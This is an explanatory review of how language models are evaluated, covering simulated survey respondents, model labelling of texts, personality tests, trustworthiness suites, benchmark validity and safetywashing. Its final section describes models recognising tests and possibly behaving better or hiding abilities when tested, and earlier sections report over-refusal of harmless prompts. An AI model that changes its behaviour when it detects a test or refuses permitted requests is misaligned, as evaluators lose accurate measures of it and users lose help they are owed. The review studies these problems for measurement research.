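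In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated foreign-policy decisions by groups, some of equals and some with a leader. The effects for simulated and human groups had the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since guessing each direction by coin toss would do at least as well 11% of the time. One of the tasks was also a version of a famous problem in which people take more risks when options are described by lives lost rather than lives saved. That effect probably appears many times in a model's training data. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly preferred the default option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, so textbook effects are a poor test of what a model can predict.

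#### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often simulate experiments that nobody has run, so they can't check the predicted effects. Instead, they check whether the model's answers resemble people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that is a good substitute. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or no intervention. Three small models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and actions. Li and Ji compared the models with two ordinary regression methods fitted to human data. The errors below are in points on a 100-point scale.

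| | Average error in one person's response | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Two regression methods | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models imitated individual responses nearly as well as the regressions did, but their estimates of the effects had errors about twice as large. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, all three models gave more realistic responses, but the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

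The models may partly infer people's actions from their beliefs. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated at 0.11 among the human participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This can't fully explain the errors in the effects, because a prompt that told the models to reason from values to behaviour raised the correlation to 0.75 but reduced most of those errors.

These results are compatible with the GPT-4 study because that study mainly measured whether a model ranks effects correctly, while Li and Ji measured the error in the size of the effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found the same pattern in one experiment, where some models reproduced the direction of the effects and others exaggerated or distorted their size. A simulation therefore seems useful for choosing which treatments to test on people, but much less useful for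 estimating how many people a treatment would persuade.

### Which groups models misrepresent

Hu and colleagues measured how much a model's SimBench score fell when it had to simulate a specific group instead of the general population.

| Groups defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
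| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drops are probably smaller for ordinary questions. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the Pew test, errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

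*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Their answers for specific groups were also less accurate overall than a simple rule that gives every group the survey's average answer. This shows that the differences the models predicted between groups added more error than information. The rule can't replace a model where no survey exists, because a researcher needs a real survey to know the average.

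Studies disagree on whether models exaggerate or flatten the differences between groups. The Pew chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate them. *Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that models make groups look more alike and flatten or reverse differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto finds both, depending on the topic. The choice of measure could also contribute to the disagreement. In the rent control example, the model shrinks the gap between renters and owners from 48 points to 10, but also gives every renter the same answer. A researcher measuring the gap between groups could fairly call that flattening, while one measuring the variation within each group could call it stereotyping.

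*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a related fault using matched prompts, which changed one demographic detail at a time in a simulated respondent's profile. The models' answers changed with every detail, including some that made no difference in the human data. A company that used such respondents to check its product for bias could find differences that don't exist among its customers, or miss real ones. Ratto found that on some questions the models' answers didn't show real differences between groups in access to services, which a government planning those services would particularly need to know about.

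### Models that label texts

Social scientists also use models to label texts, for example to mark whether a sentence in a party manifesto is about the economy. They then use the labels to test a hypothesis about the parties. Even a small error rate in the labels can change the conclusion.

Suppose human readers label 200 sentences from each of two parties and find that 60% of one party's sentences and 50% of the other's are about the economy. That gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). A model that mislabels a random 20% of all sentences would give figures of about 56% and 50%, and that gap is not significant (p = 0.23). If the model made more mistakes on one party's style of writing, it could also create a gap where none exists.

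*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling data with language models leads to wrong conclusions. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one supported by the original reference labels. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

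A dishonest researcher could distort the findings much more by trying several models and prompts and reporting only the most convenient result, and readers of the published paper would have almost no way to tell. Choosing among the set-ups in the study could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

Careful prompting did little to reduce the risk. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the type of task. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some set-ups. The small effect of prompt choice is consistent with how easy manipulation was if no style of prompt is reliably better but each rewording changes which texts the model gets wrong.

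The figure of 31% includes cases where the evidence hardly changed, such as a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.049 under the reference labels and 0.051 under the model's labels. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses close to the significance threshold and were lower for large effects. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers can greatly reduce the risk of false discoveries with a modest amount of human labelling. With only 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

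### Combining a few human answers with many model answers

Statisticians have developed a correction for such mixtures, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents support a new bus lane. It has basic facts about 10,000 randomly chosen residents and can afford to survey 500 others, also chosen at random. A model predicts an answer for everyone in both groups. The combined estimate is

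estimate = model average on the large sample + average human-minus-model difference on the small one.

Suppose the model predicts 62% support among the 10,000 and 60% among the 500, but 55% of the 500 actually say yes. The estimate is then 0.62 + (0.55 − 0.60) = 0.57. The second term measures the model's bias among the 500, whose answers are known, and adding it removes that bias from the estimate for the 10,000.

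The model does not have to be accurate for this to work. Even a badly biased model gives the right answer on average, as long as some other conditions hold:

- The 500 people must be a random sample of the same population as the 10,000, or the researchers must know how to reweight them. If mostly students reply, the correction describes the model's bias for students.
- The model, prompt and settings must be the same for both samples. A correction calculated with one prompt does not apply to another.
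- The model must not have learned from the 500 answers, because its errors on them would then look too small.
- The 10,000 profiles must represent the population. Invented profiles only tell the city what the model predicts about invented people.

The model's accuracy matters for precision. With N profiles in the large sample and n people in the small one, the variance of the estimate is

Var(model)/N + Var(human − model)/n.

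Human answers alone would give the city a margin of error of about ±4.4 points. If the model's yes-or-no predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.8, the combined estimate has a margin of about ±2.9. If the correlation is only 0.2, the margin is ±5.6, which is wider than with human answers alone.

Researchers can avoid that loss by giving the model's predictions less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and a very large N, n human answers combined with the predictions give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) human answers alone, where r is the correlation between the predictions and the human answers. At a correlation of 0.8, 500 answers would be equivalent to about 1,390. At 0.20, the average for digital twins, they would be equivalent to about 520. Peng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 for one outcome, which would raise the equivalent to about 720.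 The method can therefore save money on some questions even though the average benefit is small.

Similar corrections work for experiments. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) treat model predictions as extra measurements alongside human data and work out when each of several versions of the correction improves precision. Zhu and colleagues found that adding predictions sometimes improved estimates from a human sample that over-represented certain groups. For labelled texts, Baumann and colleagues found that two such corrections reduced the false positive rate to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher who uses either correction should therefore not treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

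### Personality tests for models

Some researchers give models personality questionnaires written for people. These typically measure broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, by asking how strongly someone agrees with statements like "I enjoy parties". Psychologists check such a questionnaire in two ways before trusting it.

Reliability means that the results are consistent. A person should get a similar score a month later, and their answers to different statements about the same trait should agree. A common measure of that agreement is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements,

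α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score).

If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the total score varies much more than the separate answers do, and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, alpha is close to 0.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A score for extraversion should agree with other tests of extraversion, not simply repeat the score for a different trait, and predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how much time people spend with others.

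Checking whether questionnaire answers are reliable and valid requires many respondents, and a model is only one. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, therefore varied the prompts, partly by adding short descriptions of people, to get many sets of answers from each of 18 models. They used two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities. For some models and prompts, the answers were reliable and valid by the usual standards, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. Prompts could also raise or lower a trait, and the change also appeared in social media posts that a model wrote.

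The best argument for these tests is that weaker models did badly on them, so a pass is not automatic. The tests can also be useful even if a model has no inner character. A company that wants a patient, friendly tutor cares about what the model writes, and a questionnaire that predicts the tone of that writing is an easy way to compare prompts.

The best argument against giving models personality questionnaires comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in tasks. The questionnaire scores did not reliably predict behaviour, and where the two were related, the relationship often differed from the one in people. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers as intended but had little consistent effect on its behaviour in the tasks. Han and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Gupta,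 Song and Anumanchipalli, who found that a model's scores changed when they reversed the order of the options or reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

High reliability may be misleading. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that simulated respondents answer more coherently than people do. A model can answer ten statements alike because they are all about sociability, which raises alpha without showing that the model would behave sociably in any other setting.

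The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared the questionnaires with different kinds of behaviour. Writing a cheerful post in a given character is much like filling in a questionnaire in that character, whereas a decision in a task may depend on other parts of the model's training. Personality scores predict single actions only modestly in people too, so an imperfect link in models would not be a serious objection. A link that is unreliable and often unlike the human one is a more serious problem, because developers depend on it when they use the score to predict behaviour. To find out whether a model flatters its users, for example, a developer would do better to count how often it agrees with their false claims than to ask it how agreeable it is.

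## Combined trustworthiness suites and the validity of tests

Trustworthiness tests, like personality questionnaires, can give a model scores that don't predict its behaviour. Researchers test trustworthiness by dividing it into separate properties, finding or building datasets for each one, and running the whole suite on many models. The results depend on which properties they include and whether each test measures what its name suggests.

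### TrustLLM and DecodingTrust

*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an influential early suite, draws eight principles from a review of about 600 papers: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tests models on the first six and omits the last two because they were too difficult to benchmark. Transparency, for example, concerns how much information people have about a system, which testers can't judge from a model's replies.

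The researchers ran more than 30 datasets on 16 models. For truthfulness, they checked, among other things, whether a model corrects a false claim in the user's question. For fairness, they checked in one test whether a model assigns different salaries to people of different sexes and races. For privacy, they tried to get the models to reveal information from the Enron emails, a large public collection of a failed company's correspondence, and nearly all the models leaked some.

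More useful models were generally more trustworthy, and the trustworthiness rankings often resembled those on general leaderboards. GPT-4, for instance, recognised stereotypes well and rejected them more reliably. But some models were safe partly because they refused too many requests. Llama 2 7B refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts.

DecodingTrust, a 2023 suite focused on GPT models, divides trustworthiness differently. Its eight parts are toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. None covers truthfulness, so a model that often invents facts could still score well.

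The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) reports TrustLLM scores from 0 to 1 for seven newer models, including Claude 4 Opus, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The total scores range only from 0.60 to 0.64, but truthfulness scores range from 0.43 to 0.62 and fairness scores from 0.38 to 0.61. GLM 4 ties with Claude 4 Opus for first place because of its fairness score of 0.61, while no other model scored above 0.45 on fairness. If the total were the average of the other five scores, GLM 4 would be fifth.

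*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a suite that keeps generating new test cases and varying their context to reduce contamination. A later paper, *TrustGen*, reports results for 39 models, some of which produce images.

### Results for newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas. Each area has a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and the overall score is the plain average of the nine. The table shows four of the areas for five well-known models. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into breaking its safety rules.

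| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Privacy | Answering harmless requests | Fairness | Overall, nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 87.9 | 68.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 94.4 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 62.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 71.2 | 76.3 |

As of late 2026, all five have successors, but the relations between the areas are still informative. Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests (the correlation was −0.39), so the problem that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2 persists. Privacy scores were only weakly related to scores in most other areas. For example, GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy.

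That drop is hard to interpret because the privacy score combines different kinds of tests. Some check whether a model reproduces email addresses or names from its training data, while another measures how closely the model's opinions about privacy match people's. A hospital worried about leaks would need to see the results separately.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose model A scores 90 for correctness and 60 for fairness, while model B scores 75 and 80. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. With a weight of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for fairness, A wins by 84 to 76. A wins whenever the weight for correctness is above 4/7, or about 57%.

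The right weights depend on what the model is used for, so no test can determine them. A firm that uses a model to look up part numbers might reasonably prefer A, while one that uses it to screen job applicants might prefer B. The second firm could require a fairness score of at least 70, which would exclude A under any weights. Such a minimum is often easier to defend than an exact weight.

Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights, for uses such as healthcare and writing code. Switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairwise orderings among the top 15 models, and GPT-4o's best and worst rankings were 13 places apart. Based on the published scores, GPT-4o would overtake GPT-5 if privacy counted for about a quarter of the total instead of a ninth. The researchers also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within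 it often changed, so a lead of a point or two means little.

Even with equal weights, areas where scores vary more have more influence on how models' averages differ. Among the top 20 models, scores for resisting jailbreaks range from 47 to 99.5, while scores for handling unfamiliar writing styles range only from 82 to 92. Each area counts for one-ninth of the average, so the jailbreak score can change a model's average by nearly six points and the writing-style score by about one.

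A suite's choice of properties also determines how much each counts in an unweighted average. Robustness would make up three-eighths of such an average in DecodingTrust and one-sixth in TrustLLM. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that no framework exists for weighing such properties against each other, and that developers of leading models rarely report results on these tests.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

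Careful weighting can't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. A maths test written in difficult English, for example, partly measures reading ability.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to examine how researchers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Experts then read those and kept 445.

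| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property being measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used only data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |

The first figure is less reassuring because 47.8% of the definitions covered contested properties, such as harmlessness. Also, 27.0% of the benchmarks relied partly on easily obtained data, which can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are simple to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

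The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 after correction for chance. The review also covers only conference papers, so it omits many tests that companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the property precisely, including what it leaves out.
- Keep unrelated skills from affecting the score.
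- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check for contamination and keep some items private.
- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
- Study the errors to see what caused them.
- Argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Solving one takes reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so they suggest letting the model write an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and having software calculate it, so that a slip in multiplication would not count as a failure of reasoning. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths but are less sure that it shows logical reasoning in general.

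### Do safety tests measure general ability?

The positive relation that Sun and colleagues found between usefulness and trustworthiness has two possible explanations. Better models may really be more trustworthy, or the tests may mostly measure how good a model is at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
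2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. It captured about 71% of the total variation and served as each model's ability score.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

Their measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation. If n models have no tied ranks and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

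ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the table, a positive correlation means that more able models got better safety scores.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with ability |
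|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with deliberate textual attacks | 0.66 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA scores correlated with general ability at least as strongly as scores on a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflect ability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with ability.

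The high correlations are more certain than the low ones. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.91, while the interval for −0.31 runs from about −0.62 to 0.09. Both intervals should be wider, because several of the models are closely related.

AdvGLUE shows how a safety score can partly measure ability. A model's accuracy on tampered sentences depends on its accuracy on ordinary sentences and on how much the tampering lowers it. Scores on the same tasks without the attacks had almost the same correlation with ability, at 0.62. Reporting the drop in accuracy, as the 2019 definition of robustness requires, would separate the effect of the tampering from the model's ordinary accuracy.

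A test whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be useful. Someone who relies on a model for facts benefits when it repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. But the correlation weakens a developer's claim to have made the model safer by some method other than making it more capable. A test scored by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation isn't a sign of quality, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

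### Tests that share a name but disagree

Another way to check a test is to compare it with others that are supposed to measure the same property. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If the benchmarks' labels are accurate, the rankings from two bias tests should be more similar than those from a bias test and a reasoning test.

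Tests of the same safety property often agreed only weakly. Several kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to ability tests than to each other. This supports part of the earlier argument.

A clear example is BBQ, a popular test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their scores on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

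Ren and colleagues had found a similar problem within BBQ. Scores on its ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37 with ability, while scores on questions whose text gives the answer had a correlation of 0.77. A high score on the latter therefore mainly shows reading comprehension.

The fairness test in DecodingTrust has a different fault. A model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from facts that include race and sex, and the test scores its predictions by demographic parity. A model that has learned more about real income gaps may reproduce them in its predictions and get a worse score.

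The method of scoring also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same format, such as free text graded by a model judge, tended to rank models alike even when they were meant to measure different properties. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings better than being meant to measure the same property did.

Weak agreement between tests is not always a fault. Desai and colleagues compare safety properties to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. Privacy could be similar, since keeping training data secret and judging when to share a patient's details are different skills. But a suite that averages such tests should also publish the separate scores, because two models with the same average may have opposite weaknesses.

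Tests of agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Scores on two of them, R-Judge and AgentHarm, had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but only 0.02 among all 18. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent. Comparing models' scores with that of such a trivial strategy takes almost no effort and should be routine.

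*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found them valid for concrete kinds of harm but largely invalid for those that depend on norms or context. This matches the pattern in the definitions Bean and colleagues reviewed, since people disagree more about what is offensive than about what is poisonous.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is a safe assumption for a sentiment classifier, which gives a review the same label in either setting. But a language model can sometimes tell that a prompt comes from a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. In a 2024 test, Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place sentence in a long document and suggested that someone had inserted it "to test if I was paying attention".

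A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use. It might also behave worse, either because it concludes that nobody will be hurt or because it is deliberately hiding an ability. Suppose a model leaks confidential data in 10% of real cases but in only 1% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases and treats the rest as real, the measured leak rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Running more cases would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

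One way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it records of conversations and ask which are tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They started with 20 questions, four of them from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, and selected up to five that worked best for each model. One question asks whether the exchange seems to come from a real need. A record's score is the share of "test" answers it receives. The researchers calculated how often a random test record scores higher than a random record of real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

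The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83, but they used a different mix of records and questions, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates can leave out many cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A third method uses a model's activations, its internal lists of numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on activations could separate test prompts from real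 ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7.

These figures don't measure how often a model changes its behaviour during tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested otherwise, and it could also answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues took their records of real use from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. The style of the model that wrote a record also affected the result. Every model they checked rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models.

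Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the activations linked to recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several in which doing so altered safety-related behaviour, so recognition can affect results rather than just correlate with them. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can use the same technique to suppress recognition and rerun the test.

Evaluators without that access can try to make tests look more like real use. Researchers at OpenAI take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend publishing how recognisable each test is alongside its results. On many of the benchmarks they examined, leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time, so good behaviour on those benchmarks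 is weak evidence of good behaviour in use.
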